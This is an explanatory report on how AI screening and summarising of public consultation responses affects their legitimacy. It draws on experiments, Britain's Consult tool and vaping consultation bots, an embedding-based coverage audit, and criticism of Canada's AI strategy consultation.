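*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) tested how much it matters that people keep the final say. In 2019, 572 people in Germany each read one of three descriptions of how the European Union might set its annual budget. In one, politicians did everything, as they do now. In another, an AI proposed the budget and politicians decided on it. In the third, an AI set the budget. All participants saw the same pie chart of spending, so only the process differed.

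The table shows how the two AI versions compared with the human one on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What people rated | AI proposes, politicians decide | AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Input legitimacy (whether people like them could take part and have influence) | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Throughput legitimacy (whether the process was fair and appropriate) | No clear difference | −0.35 |
| Output legitimacy: acceptance of the budget | No clear difference | −0.35 |
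| Output legitimacy: whether the budget would meet its goals | No clear difference | −0.22 |

Participants thus saw nothing unfair in letting an AI write the proposal as long as politicians decided. The wording of the descriptions suggests that they needed politicians to debate the proposal and be able to change it, as the EU institutions did in the version where politicians decided. In the version where the AI decided, it was evidently not enough that the EU's auditors checked the AI's model and two members of the European Commission signed the result.

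This could explain why mentioning a human did not help in other experiments. Readers could not tell how much the person had done from either the "human + AI" label on medical advice or the statement that someone had reviewed the AI's work. By contrast, the EU politicians kept the job that people expect politicians to do, and the journalists in Altay and Gilardi's explanations still chose the topic. A ministry might therefore do better to write that officials chose the themes and rewrote some of the AI's matches than that they "checked the results", though nobody has compared the two wordings.

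The drop in input legitimacy is more worrying for a consultation, since its purpose is to give people influence. The drop was about a quarter of a standard deviation, close to the penalty that Germans gave AI moderators. But the budget AI worked from economic and administrative data and, unlike consultation software, took no account of people's opinions. The wording may also have exaggerated the drop, because only the human version of the three descriptions called the European Parliament "democratically elected". Even the all-human process averaged only 1.9 out of 5.

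Like the German survey on AI moderators, this experiment measured a process effect. The participants were volunteers, most with higher education, who answered more than three years before ChatGPT was released.

### What 144 people thought of Consult

The most detailed evidence on a real consultation tool comes from Britain. Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* describes 18 small-group discussions about Consult, a tool built by the Incubator for AI. Nesta, a research foundation, ran the discussions with the Incubator in May and June 2025. The 144 participants spent about three and a half hours watching videos and talking. They learned how officials analyse consultations, how Consult finds themes and lets officials change them, what could go wrong, and what the developers were doing about it.

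By the end, 60% felt positive about the tool and 18% negative, and 67% thought it would benefit consultations. Only 42% were comfortable with the level of risk, and 34% were not. Some people evidently supported the tool despite misgivings, perhaps because they were unhappy with current consultations. Only 27% were satisfied with how the government runs them.

Nesta also reports that 85% considered human oversight a necessary safeguard, but participants were choosing up to three of six safeguards that mattered most to them. Each safeguard would have received 50% if everyone had picked three at random, so oversight was a clear priority. The other 15% did not necessarily reject it, and some participants objected that all six should be compulsory.

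A ministry could also truthfully use "human oversight" to describe very different practices. Participants discussed the example of an analyst who assigns themes to a sample of responses so that officials can compare them with the tool's. They wanted more checking on weighty or sensitive subjects, and staff experienced enough to do it well. In the disability benefits trial, by contrast, reviewers edited the software's own matches, taking a median of 19 seconds. People who picture the first practice when officials are following the second will trust the ministry more than it deserves.

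Participants disagreed about whether to tell the public about the AI tool. Several groups thought transparency was right in principle but might deter people from responding if they did not understand the tool's limited role. Nesta advised departments to disclose the tool in simple language, take extra steps to avoid deterring people, and monitor how many people respond and how diverse they are. Monitoring would show whether AI deters the same kinds of people from consultations as it did from the imagined discussions in Germany.

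The discussions had no control group, so they cannot show how much the explanation changed anyone's mind. The share of participants who trusted public bodies to use AI responsibly rose from 34% to 45% during the sessions. That might reflect what they learned about Consult, or the experience of being heard by a government team in a well-run discussion. The developers and an independent expert reviewed the video scripts, and the developers' involvement may have made the account of the tool more positive. Chance alone could move a figure like 60% by about eight points in a sample of this size.

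No ministry can give every respondent three and a half hours of explanation, so these figures are roughly the best a notice could achieve. Even after that much explanation, more than three quarters of participants remained concerned that someone could manipulate the model with misleading text.

### Benefits, risks and reasons

Ministries tend to mention the benefits of AI. In an experiment by Wuttke and colleagues on tax, welfare and bail decisions, doing so raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but the feeling of losing control also rose, from 4.14 to about 4.5. When the description added a risk, such as dependence on the AI, that feeling rose to about 5.4, and trust fell below its level for human officials.

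The change was large enough to reverse opinions about policy. Among people who had read about human officials, 45% wanted the state to use more AI, while about two thirds of those who had read about one of the risks wanted it to use less.

An honest notice could do less damage than the experiment's descriptions of risk, which were closer to accounts of a scandal. In one of the tax examples, the government had dismissed so many tax inspectors that nobody could find the cause of the AI's mistakes. Another ended with a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". The comparison on benefits was also lopsided, because the human officials were slow and made careless errors. No participant read a sentence like one a careful ministry might write, such as "the software can miss unusual points, so officials read a sample of responses in full". Nesta's participants did hear about risks and safeguards together,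 and most of them stayed positive.

The findings also come from decisions about individuals, who usually have more to lose from an error than the nurse does. But she may worry more about control, because she responded in order to have some influence.

Claims about benefits are more convincing if people can test them. Nesta's participants liked the idea of saving money, but they asked what the software would cost and what the government would do with the savings. The Incubator for AI replied that the model fees for one recent consultation came to less than £240. It did not yet have figures for development costs or environmental impact but said it hoped to add them. Saying where the saved staff time went would answer the second question and address the suspicion that officials use AI because they care less.

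A notice about software may matter less to people than an explanation of the decision. In *Transparency actually*, the political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht reports an experiment with 1,099 participants on political decisions. Those who thought the process was transparent also thought it was fairer and were more willing to accept the result. But their impression depended mainly on cues, such as an outsider's statement about how open the process was, and much less on its actual openness. Actual transparency had no direct effect on acceptance. A ministry might therefore gain more perceived legitimacy from a respected organisation's praise for its openness than from opening its records, even though the praise would not improve the process.

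The effect of openness on legitimacy also depends on what people learn from it. In *When does transparency generate legitimacy?*, de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues call it naïve to assume a straightforward link between transparency and legitimacy. They tested decisions in schools, which an earlier version of the paper, *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, covers in more detail. People accepted the procedure more readily when decision-makers carefully explained their reasons afterwards, even if they had decided in private. Showing people the whole discussion worked better than explaining the reasons afterwards only when the discussion was respectful and rational.

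This suggests that a paragraph on why the ministry did or did not act on the problem with accents could help the nurse more than a page about language models. A count of how many people raised each theme can't replace that paragraph, because it gives no reason for the decision. But even good reasons may have a limited effect on her. In *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, de Fine Licht (2014) argues that transparency is less effective when a decision involves trade-offs over life, death or well-being, and a rule on hospital diagnosis involves such trade-offs.

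### Seeing and hearing what others said

With all of these notices, people have to take the ministry's word for what happened. Access to the responses lets them check for themselves, and even limited access may help. Altay and Gilardi describe a study by Toff and Simon in which readers trusted news articles less when a label attributed them to AI, but much of that drop in trust disappeared when the article came with a list of the sources the AI had used.

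In the MIT experiment in *AI and Collective Decisions*, 181 Americans voted on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong preference for hiring domestic workers before foreign ones. About half had earlier talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. After voting, about half of the participants could explore a map of the people interviewed, while the others went straight to the result. The researchers varied the interview and the map independently, which produced four groups of 42 to 48 people.

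Each figure on the map represented a real interviewee. A language model had estimated from the interview how likely that person was to support the proposal, and the estimate determined the figure's position. Participants had to open three profiles, one each from people with low, medium and high predicted support, and could then open more. They could read extracts and hear the interviewee's voice. Those who had been interviewed could also hear their own recording and object if the model had misjudged their position. On average, participants opened about four profiles and listened for six minutes.

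Everyone then learned that the vote had gone against them, so the experiment tested the map on the people who are hardest to win over. The table shows the map's effects in standard deviations.

| What people rated | Effect of the map | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of how the decision came about | +0.77 | below .001 |
| Trust in the outcome | +0.71 | below .001 |
| Willingness to comply with the decision | +0.34 | .06 |
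| Feeling that their input mattered | +0.29 | .06 |

The map clearly improved understanding and trust. Its effects on compliance and on the sense of having had an influence were less than half as large and could be due to chance. The compliance result matters at least as much for perceived legitimacy as the trust result. The gap between understanding and the sense of influence also fits the study of VoicesView, whose users felt better represented but no more confident that the council listened.

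The figure of 0.71 for trust applies only to people who had not given an interview. The researchers estimate that the map's effect was 0.53 lower among those who had, which leaves 0.18. With groups this small, the true effect for interviewed people could easily be zero. The researchers suggest that these people felt more invested and took losing harder, which resembles Folger's frustration effect. People who have written a consultation response are more like the interviewed participants, so a ministry should not expect a gain of 0.71 among them.

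Among people who did not see the map, those interviewed by the AI felt more heard than those who were not, by 0.51 standard deviations, but the interview did not noticeably change their trust in the outcome. Speaking at length and seeing what others had said seem to have met different needs.

This experiment tested the effect of inspection, not disclosure. Every participant, with or without the map, read that an AI model had generated the proposals from interviews, so the experiment cannot show how that notice affected anyone. It also cannot separate the effect of the voices from that of the map's other features, such as the spread of opinion and the average level of support. The comparison group saw only the result and a brief statement about the majority, and one member dismissed the process as "some bull". A plain page of vote counts and reasons might have produced much of the same gain.

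### Real voices and a preset result

The researchers had decided in advance that every participant would lose the vote. To make the loss believable, they chose the interviewees on each participant's map so that most of them disagreed with that participant about the $30 minimum wage. The recordings themselves were genuine.

This was a reasonable way to study how people react to losing, and it also showed how little inspection protects them. One participant correctly suspected that the percentages were not real. After hearing the recording of their own interview among the profiles, the participant concluded, also correctly, that the profiles were genuine, but this had no bearing on the percentages. Another participant, who had given an interview but never saw the map, thought the process was "rigged", so in one respect the people with less to inspect judged it more accurately.

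A ministry could mislead people in the same way using only real comments, by publishing moving responses from both sides but choosing them so that the rule it wanted appeared to have majority support. It might do this by accident if its software picks out the most detailed or vivid responses and people on one side tend to write more. Readers would understand the arguments better and trust the result more, but they would be wrong about what most respondents had said.

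The nurse can most easily check her own comment. If the ministry shows her how it categorised the comment, she can confirm that her point was recorded under "strong accents", or object if it was filed under "accuracy of AI tools". But a correct match on one comment is weak evidence about 100,000 others. To check the overall results, she would need the number of comments the ministry filtered out and either all the responses, with personal details removed, or a random sample that the ministry did not choose.

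Very few respondents would read that much, but not all of them would need to. Journalists, campaign groups and researchers could look for missing themes, and independent auditors could compare the summary with the originals. De Fine Licht's results suggest that people would respond to an outsider's verdict even if they never opened the data. Their trust would then depend on someone who could have found a mistake and was free to report it.

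## How screening and summarising change what officials see

An auditor who compared a ministry's report with the original comments could find that software had removed comments that should have counted, or that the ministry had kept every comment but published a summary that left out what some of them said.

To judge whether a ministry deserves to lose trust, researchers need the filter's error rate and some measure of what the summary omits, not just surveys.

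### Ninety thousand responses from bots

In October 2023 the British government asked the public about banning tobacco sales to anyone born since 2009 and about restricting vapes. Its *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that 118,756 responses arrived in eight weeks and that 90,835, or 76%, came from bots. Officials removed these and analysed the other 27,921.

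The removed responses did not move through the form as a person filling it in by hand would. Many were duplicates, and they arrived rapidly from a small number of internet addresses. Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath later studied the episode for the journal *Tobacco Control*. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) calls their work the first peer-reviewed evidence of such interference in a public health consultation.

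Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that all but two of the removed responses answered only three of the 71 questions that *The tobacco industry at the health–environment nexus* counts in the consultation. None included a written comment, and more than 99.9% opposed the restrictions. If the government had counted every response, 81.3% would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, when 79.6% supported them once the bots were excluded.

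*Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'* (Bowthorpe, 2026) attributes the responses to AI, as do other press reports, but Maani and Gilmore do not say what technology produced them. A program can tick three boxes without a language model. The health department has not disclosed its exact detection methods, so this case is about screening software in general.

Here screening protected the decision's legitimacy. Without it, ministers could have followed a fake majority, or rejected it and appeared to defy the public. Real opponents of the ban would then have believed that four in five respondents agreed with them. Folger found that having a say made people more dissatisfied in a similar situation.

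Ireland's own consultation on vaping had less protection. It was meant for residents only, but a US lobbying group with links to the tobacco industry publicised it abroad. The Irish department had not collected identifying information, so it could not tell whether any response was fraudulent, according to The Irish Times' *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions government told* (2024). Anonymity may encourage people to be frank, but it also makes fake responses much harder to detect.

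### How many real people a filter can remove

The British government says it identified the bots "unambiguously", but it gives no error rate in its account of its methods. The rate matters more than usual here because nearly all the removed responses opposed the restrictions, so any genuine responses removed by mistake would almost all have come from opponents.

The table shows what different error rates would mean, assuming that all 27,921 remaining respondents answered the question on disposable vapes and that everyone who did not support the restrictions opposed them.

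| Share of removed responses that came from real people | Real people removed | Share of all real opponents removed | Support for restrictions if they had counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 79.6% |
| 1% | 908 | 14% | 77.1% |
| 5% | 4,542 | 44% | 68.5% |
| 18% | About 16,500 | 74% | 50% |

The majority for the restrictions is therefore safe unless the filter was wrong about nearly one in five of the responses it removed, which seems very unlikely given the evidence. But even a 1% error rate would have removed about one in seven of the real opponents. An error of that size wouldn't matter to a minister who only wants to know which side is larger, but it would matter to an opponent who wants to know whether her response counted.

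A careful filter could make this mistake with answers sent through a campaign website. If the site collected its supporters' answers and forwarded them automatically, they could arrive as duplicates from a few internet addresses and skip the normal path through the form, although a real person had chosen each answer. Nothing suggests that this happened in 2023, but campaigns can produce very large numbers of responses. They accounted for 665,989 of the 668,433 responses to an earlier British consultation on plain cigarette packaging.

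Maani and Gilmore tried to check the filter. The department first refused their request for all the responses because of the cost. It then refused a narrower request, citing the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions for national security (section 24) and law enforcement (section 31). They eventually received a summary table and a file of the answers, but not the technical records they needed to verify the classification. Outsiders could not look up the genuine responses either. *The tobacco industry at the health–environment nexus* relied on submissions from 13 named organisations that a journalist had obtained, whereas 111 submissions to two Scottish consultations could be downloaded.

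The department has a reason to keep its methods secret, since a detailed account would help the next campaign evade them. But it could publish an error rate without revealing how the filter works. Suppose an independent auditor with access to the technical records examined 300 randomly chosen removed responses and found none from real people. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditor could be fairly confident that the rate was lower. A stricter test would be sensible for a filter that affects only one side. If the auditor found no real people among 3,000 removed responses, they could be equally confident that the rate was below 0.1%, or about 90 people wrongly removed.

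A filter can also miss fakes, and Maani told the Guardian that "what we can't catch, we don't know about". The word "unambiguously" suggests that officials kept doubtful cases, which protects real people but may have left some bots among the 27,921. The bots of 2023 were crude, whereas a language model could answer all 71 questions and write a different comment each time.

The same consultation handled another group more openly. Every respondent had to declare any links to the tobacco industry, and 307 declared some. The government analysed their responses and reported their views throughout, but did not consider those views when deciding the policy, because an international treaty requires it to protect health policy from the industry's interests. People can see whom this rule affected and what those respondents said, even if they disagree with the rule.

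### Real people with machine-written comments

A bot filter checks whether a person sent the response, which is no longer enough when a person sends a comment that AI wrote. DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* reports on a campaign by the tobacco company during a European Commission consultation. Posters in tobacco shops carried a code that people could scan with their phones to open an online tool. They answered multiple-choice questions, and the tool could then write a first-person text for them to send to the Commission. People in the Netherlands did this more than 700 times.

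The broadcaster NOS and the journalism platform Pointer ran about 65,000 responses from 15 countries through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram classed about 30% of all the responses, and 71% of the Dutch ones, as AI-written. The Commission said it would take AI campaigns into account when weighing the responses. Philip Morris called its campaign a legitimate contribution and denied steering anyone's answers. A group of Dutch lung specialists said the campaign's tool helped opponents of the rules build their arguments but offered supporters nothing.

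An AI detector cannot settle this dispute, because it estimates whether AI wrote a comment, not whether the sender believes it. A smoker who scanned the code may strongly oppose the rules. A nurse who writes poorly in the consultation's language may have asked a chatbot to tidy up an account of her own ward. A filter that removed all AI-written text would discard both their comments and keep one that a lobbyist wrote without AI.

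Similar arguments are also weak evidence of fraud. When responses to a consultation on nicotine taxes were suspected of coming from bots, The Critic, a British magazine, argued that the supposed "talking points" were obvious things for ordinary people to write. A ministry could avoid much of the problem by grouping the campaign's texts, reporting how many people sent them and describing the argument once. Officials would then see the campaign's scale and content without mistaking hundreds of generated texts for hundreds of independent accounts.

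### Measuring what a summary leaves out

Officials still had to condense the vaping responses that passed the filter. The consultation had 27 boxes for written answers of up to 300 words each. Officials sorted organisations' comments by hand, but for individuals' comments they used topic modelling, a statistical method that groups texts by the words they share. At least two officials then looked at each group of words, along with sample quotations, and chose a theme for it.

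Measuring how much summarising loses is difficult because every summary leaves things out. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, proposes a method and applies it to two topics in Canada's consultation on AI policy: education and skills, and safe AI and public trust. The official report, which combines AI output with officials' editing, covers each topic in six sentences.

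The method relies on an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, or list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions match. It is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The coverage of submission *i* is its highest similarity to any sentence in the summary:

c(i) = max over *j* of cos(eᵢ, sⱼ)

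Here eᵢ is the vector for the submission and sⱼ is the vector for summary sentence *j*. Because the score uses the highest value, a submission scores well if just one summary sentence is close to it.

In an invented example, three people respond and the summary has two sentences. Each vector has three numbers, which stand for rules, schools and opposition to AI. The first sentence, "Respondents wanted stronger rules for AI", has the vector (1, 0, 0), and the second, "Respondents wanted schools to teach AI skills", has the vector (0, 1, 0). Real vectors in the audit have 3,072 numbers, which don't have such simple meanings. All the vectors in the example have length 1, so you get the cosine similarity of two vectors by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results.

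| Submission | Vector | Similarity to first sentence | Similarity to second sentence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: "A regulator should approve risky AI" | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| Ben: "Teach pupils about AI and regulate it" | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cara: "Keep AI out of schools" | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Mahajan's April 2026 version classed people as "excluded" if their coverage was more than one standard deviation below the average. In the example, the average is 0.79 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the cutoff is 0.64 and only Cara is excluded. If a much worse summary lowered everyone's coverage by 0.3, the average and the cutoff would also fall by 0.3, and Cara would still be the only person excluded.

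This makes the April version's headline figures much less striking. It reported that the summaries effectively excluded 16.9% of participants on education and 15.3% on trust. But in any bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of values lie more than one standard deviation below the average, so a very good summary and a very bad one could both produce that figure. When Mahajan moved the cutoff on education to half a standard deviation below the average, the excluded share rose to 31.8%, and at two standard deviations it fell to 1.6%. A perfect bell curve would give 30.9% and 2.3%.

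### Why the comparison with random text changed

The April version also reported that the official summaries had lower average coverage than submissions chosen at random. Mahajan drew six submissions at random, treated them as the six sentences of a summary, and repeated this 2,000 times. Average coverage was 9.1% lower for the official summary on education than for the random submissions, and 8.0% lower for the one on trust.

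The comparison unfairly favoured whole submissions. Each one combined a person's answers to up to three questions, so it could be far longer than a sentence and cover more subjects. Submissions also tend to resemble one another in style because they all answer the same questions, while a government summary is written in the third person.

In a later version, Mahajan compared the official summaries with random text of exactly the same length. This time the official summaries had higher average coverage, although whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding model. The change of comparison is probably the main reason for the reversal. The audit's earlier finding that Canada's summaries were worse than random has been superseded.

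The later version does show that the summaries could have scored better. Mahajan built summaries of the same length from extracts of submissions and tested them on submissions that were not used to choose the extracts. They improved both average coverage and the coverage of the people covered least, so a lack of space was not the only reason for low coverage. However, extracts chosen for high coverage should do well on a test of coverage, and a minister could find a string of quotations harder to follow than the official summary.

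It also corrects how the April version described its sample. The 5,253 "respondents" were records from 2,861 people, most of whom had answered on both topics.

### Whose comments had low coverage

The cutoff guarantees that some people will have low coverage, but it doesn't determine who they are. Mahajan grouped submissions with similar vectors. If low coverage had been spread evenly, about 16% of each group would have fallen below the cutoff. In the April version, 78.6% of the group that criticised educational technology fell below it, as did 88.1% of the group that distrusted oversight of AI. In some of the groups that agreed more with the policy, almost nobody did. The later version reports the same concentration among critics of educational technology and people who distrusted technology and oversight.

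Some concentration was inevitable, because each group consists of texts with similar vectors, and such texts tend to have similar coverage. One group had to have the lowest coverage, but the method did not require that group to be the critics, or to be the critics on both topics.

In the German survey on online discussions, people who saw more risk in AI were the most put off by AI moderators. If summaries also reflect these people's comments least, some of their distrust may be justified, even if it looks like prejudice against AI. A ministry could be mistaken if it assured them that its software treats everyone alike.

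People with low coverage on one topic were also more likely to have low coverage on the other. Of the 2,392 people who answered on both, 154 fell below the cutoff twice, compared with about 54 expected if the two results were unrelated. Mahajan suggests that writing style is part of the reason. The shortest fifth of submissions had coverage about 0.04 lower than longer ones, after adjustment for other features of the text. Submissions that used words such as "must" and "essential" had coverage about 0.02 higher. But people who distrust AI in schools probably distrust it elsewhere too, so their opinions could also explain the repeated low coverage.

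Before the report came out, the law professor Teresa Scassa raised a similar concern, according to meadowlakeNOW. She warned that software might treat formal submissions from industry differently from passionate ones by people worried about their jobs. Mahajan's data do not include respondents' backgrounds, so they cannot show whether that happened. The audit also left out French-language responses (71 on education and 83 on trust), so it cannot show how well the summaries represented French speakers.

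### Whether similar wording means representation

The coverage measure can give a respectable score to a summary that misreports someone's opinion. In the invented example, Cara's coverage of 0.60 comes entirely from a sentence that reports the opposite of what she thinks. Her response and that sentence are both about AI in schools, so their vectors are fairly close. A minister reading such a summary could wrongly conclude that people like Cara want more AI lessons.

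The measure can also understate how well a summary covers a submission. Mahajan gives the example of a submission that says AI will destroy the teaching profession, which a summary might turn into "concerns about job displacement". The two texts are only moderately similar, but the summary has not ignored the point. Mahajan therefore treats low coverage as a reason to investigate, not as proof of exclusion. In the official summary on trust, one of the six sentences reports strong scepticism and calls for strict regulation, yet most of the group that distrusted oversight still fell below the cutoff. The sentence may have missed what those people meant, since someone who distrusts regulators may not want more regulation, or it may have expressed their point in different words.

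Changing the embedding model also changes individual results. Two other models put people on the same side of the cutoff as the main one in 86% to 91% of cases. Much of that agreement would be expected by chance. Two models that each put a random 16% of people below the cutoff would agree in about 73% of cases, because most people would be above both cutoffs. The same groups did worst under all three models, so the findings about groups are more reliable than any one person's score.

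The April version also found that only 13.2% of the key phrases in submissions on education appeared in the summary, and concluded that this was "inconsistent with good-faith compression". But even a fair summary would have missed most of them, because the submissions contained 2,272 distinct key phrases and the summary only 30. The paper's comparisons of particular passages are stronger evidence. One sentence in the summary on education said that respondents emphasised critical thinking over narrow technical training. In the submissions closest to that sentence, respondents wanted critical thinking and the humanities to replace training focused on AI. Where supporters of workforce skills disagreed with critics of educational technology, the summary gave only the supporters' side.

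A fair summary also needs a standard for how much space to give each opinion. One possible standard comes from voting theory, in which a group large enough to fill one of six seats should get at least one representative it supports. In a six-sentence summary of the 2,757 submissions on trust, any view shared by about 460 people would get a sentence that states it accurately. This would protect a large group of critics but not the nurse, since only four people mentioned strong accents. Her point matters despite the small number because it may be new to the minister. A summary therefore needs a separate place for rare points, such as the list that the Department for Transport's tool keeps.

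Participants in *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* asked for well-sourced information. Citations like those in VoicesView let readers follow links to check whether a summary invented or distorted a comment. They don't help readers find comments the summary left out, because no sentence links to them.

### Comparisons with human analysts

AI may not have caused the low coverage in Canada's report. BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* quotes the government's statement that human reviewers "validated and refined" the AI's analyses, so officials may have removed the critics' points or failed to restore them. The comparison summaries in Mahajan's April version included random submissions, extracts and an AI paraphrase of the official text, but none written from scratch by an analyst. Analysts limited to six sentences might have left out the same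 people.

Most direct comparisons with human work concern sorting. FutureScot's *Scottish Government first in UK to use AI tool* reports that the government used Consult on 2,000 responses about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, and that the tool's results were nearly identical to those of officials. This is reassuring about common themes, but overall agreement can be excellent even when the software misses every point as rare as the nurse's. If officials had found a theme in four of the 2,000 responses and the software had missed it completely, the two counts would differ by only 0.2 percentage points. A better test would take the rare points that careful readers had found and report how many the software also found.

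Research on news suggests that a summary may also lose the personal tone of the original and be less engaging. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) examined summaries by AI tools built into three web browsers. The tools made 80.3% of the unclear articles clearer, 72.7% of articles with a personal tone more objective, and 78.0% of the most engaging articles less engaging. News readers may welcome these changes, but in a consultation they could turn the nurse's story about a patient whose words the software garbled into "some respondents raised concerns about accuracy". That statement would be true, but it would give a minister less reason to act.

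Officials who write summaries by hand also lose detail from people's stories, and Canada could test whether they lose more or less than AI does. It could give analysts and a language model the same random sample of submissions and the same six-sentence limit. Respondents could then judge whether each summary stated their view correctly, without knowing which was written by AI.

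## Public input on AI policy in Canada, Britain and AI companies

Canada and Britain have each asked the public about AI policy and received more than 11,000 responses. Canada sorted them with language models, while Britain promised that a person would read every one. Canada's process drew heavy criticism, but Britain's decision to use human readers seems not to have. Much of the Canadian criticism was about things other than the use of AI to read responses, and the two consultations differed in many other ways, so this contrast doesn't establish that people object to AI reading their views on AI.

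### What Canada disclosed and withheld

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) consulted the public in October 2025 to prepare a national AI strategy. It asked 26 questions, and the 11,300 respondents answered an average of about six each. Six weeks after the deadline, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, told reporters that an AI platform built inside the government was translating and summarising the comments (Karadeglija, 2025, *Ottawa using AI to review public comments on its national AI strategy*). By then, respondents who objected could no longer change or withhold their responses.

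In its February 2026 report, ISED described its use of AI in detail. It named the four models and explained that they had cleaned the responses and sorted them into themes and subthemes. Staff had reviewed the work at several stages, and outside researchers had advised on the method, including how to find minority opinions. ISED also acknowledged copying or paraphrasing some of the report's text from the system's output.

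They still could not judge the quality of the work. Writing in BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, the political scientist Blair Attard-Frost pointed out that ISED had not explained its prompts, criteria for classifying responses or procedures for human review. It also had not identified which passages came from a model, or let respondents opt out of having a language model process their answers. Three of the four models came from American companies, and Attard-Frost asked whether any personal data had left Canada. ISED called the system "internal" without giving details. Attard-Frost accepts that large consultations need some automation, but objects to automation that outsiders can't check.

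ISED gave one accuracy figure, a success rate of at least 90% in matching responses to "specific intents". It did not explain who judged success, how many responses were checked, or whether a partly correct match counted. If the figure applies to all 64,600 answers, the system could have misclassified as many as 6,460. Random errors would matter little, but the overall rate could also hide errors concentrated among critical answers. If 3,000 answers rejected the government's whole approach to AI, and the system misclassified all of them but no others, its success rate would still be above 95%. A separate success rate for critical answers would reveal such errors.

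ISED published the responses, with names removed, on the government's open data site, so researchers did not need freedom of information requests, as they had for Britain's vaping consultation. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa argues that ISED's openness allowed others to criticise its analysis. She suspects that governments have already used AI on other consultations without disclosing it. ISED may therefore have attracted more criticism than departments that used AI less carefully.

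Publishing responses also carries a privacy risk. Attard-Frost warned that personal anecdotes and job descriptions could still identify people. Some opposition politicians wanted less anonymity because they worried about fake responses. One MP moved that ISED hand over the names of everyone who made a submission, according to Global News' *AI strategy must prioritize trust as Canadians voice skepticism* (2026). A list of names might expose some fakes, but it could also deter an employee from criticising her company's use of AI.

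### What outsiders found when they checked

Solomon had appointed a task force of 28 experts, and ISED used the same software on their 32 reports. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Michael Geist, a law professor and colleague of Scassa's, describes uploading all 32 to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asking for the major themes and areas of disagreement. He found that some experts wanted rules quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow companies down and put Canadian ones at a disadvantage. Some also said slow procurement and delayed funding decisions were holding the country back. ISED's summary had turned these views into a list of balanced priorities that everyone seemed to share.

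Geist's check shared some of the weaknesses of ISED's analysis, because he too relied on models to summarise the reports. He had also asked the models for disagreements, which they will usually produce when asked. But Jaxson Khan, a former ISED adviser, looked through some of the reports and came to a similar view. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* quotes his conclusion that the "diagnosis is often remarkably consistent, but the prescriptions are not".

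The software may not have caused the smoothing. Officials edited the report, and Scassa notes that people put a spin on things all the time. She worries that a technical account of the method can make a selective summary look objective. ISED encouraged that impression by calling its reporting "thorough" and "unbiased".

ISED's summary also did not indicate how many people held each opinion. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* describes an attempt to find out by counting keywords in the published responses. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. Of the narrower themes, economic growth appeared in 35%, ethical harms in 32%, environmental harms in 27% and productivity in 21%.

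ISED's report put adoption of AI second because it followed the order of the survey. BetaKit had suggested that this placement made productivity look more important than it was. Keyword counts show what people wrote about, not what they thought of it, so someone who dismissed fears about privacy would count as mentioning a harm. Some common words were also in the questions. ISED had asked about "ethically grounded" research and the "business enabling environment", so people who repeated those phrases could have added to the counts for ethics and the environment.

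The near tie between benefits and harms fits ISED's statement that respondents were divided between optimism and scepticism, so it doesn't show that the summary misreported their views. Mahajan's audit is better evidence of a problem, because it found that some critics had the lowest coverage. But BetaKit did provide numbers, which ISED could have done more easily because it had already sorted the responses into categories. When BetaKit asked how ISED had weighted the responses, the minister's office pointed to the published summary and data without answering.

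Solomon defended the method before a parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #26 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). He said that AI had cut the work from eight months to eight days, that its summaries were "not determinative", and that anyone could read the responses. He also said that he and his team had personally read the task force's reports. People who care about being listened to could reasonably resent that the minister read the reports of the 28 experts he had chosen but left the views of the 11,300 people who had volunteered them to software and the staff who checked it.

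### Complaints that came before the AI

Many of the consultation's critics objected to it before Solomon announced the AI analysis in December 2025. On 31 October, the last day for responses, about 160 individuals and civil society groups sent him an open letter, the *Lettre ouverte au ministre de l'Intelligence artificielle et de l'Innovation numérique* (2025). They thought that a month was too short, that the survey favoured business interests and used leading language, and that the task force lacked advocates for human rights.

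Scassa criticised the consultation but accepted the use of AI to analyse the comments. She accused the task force of leaning towards industry, and said that a one-month deadline favoured large organisations with plenty of resources. She told Karadeglija that she would be surprised if the government weren't using AI on the comments. She considered it a valid way to pick out themes and detect letter-writing campaigns, although she warned that it could miss nuances.

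Problems with a consultation's design can still affect an AI summary of the responses. The group behind the open letter said it would boycott the consultation, and it set up a rival People's Consultation on AI. It promised to publish all submissions and share them with the government, according to Obvia, a Quebec research network. If the sharpest critics stay away, any summary of the remaining responses will look more favorable to AI, whether a person or a model writes it.

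The questions could have had a similar effect. One was "What supports would make our champions own the podium?", meaning how the government could help Canadian AI companies win. Adoption, commercialisation and the growth of Canadian companies each had its own topic, while safety and public trust shared one. People who wanted Canada to slow down often had to say so in answer to a question about speeding up, and ISED then classified their answers by question and topic. Human analysts using the same headings would have had the same difficulty.

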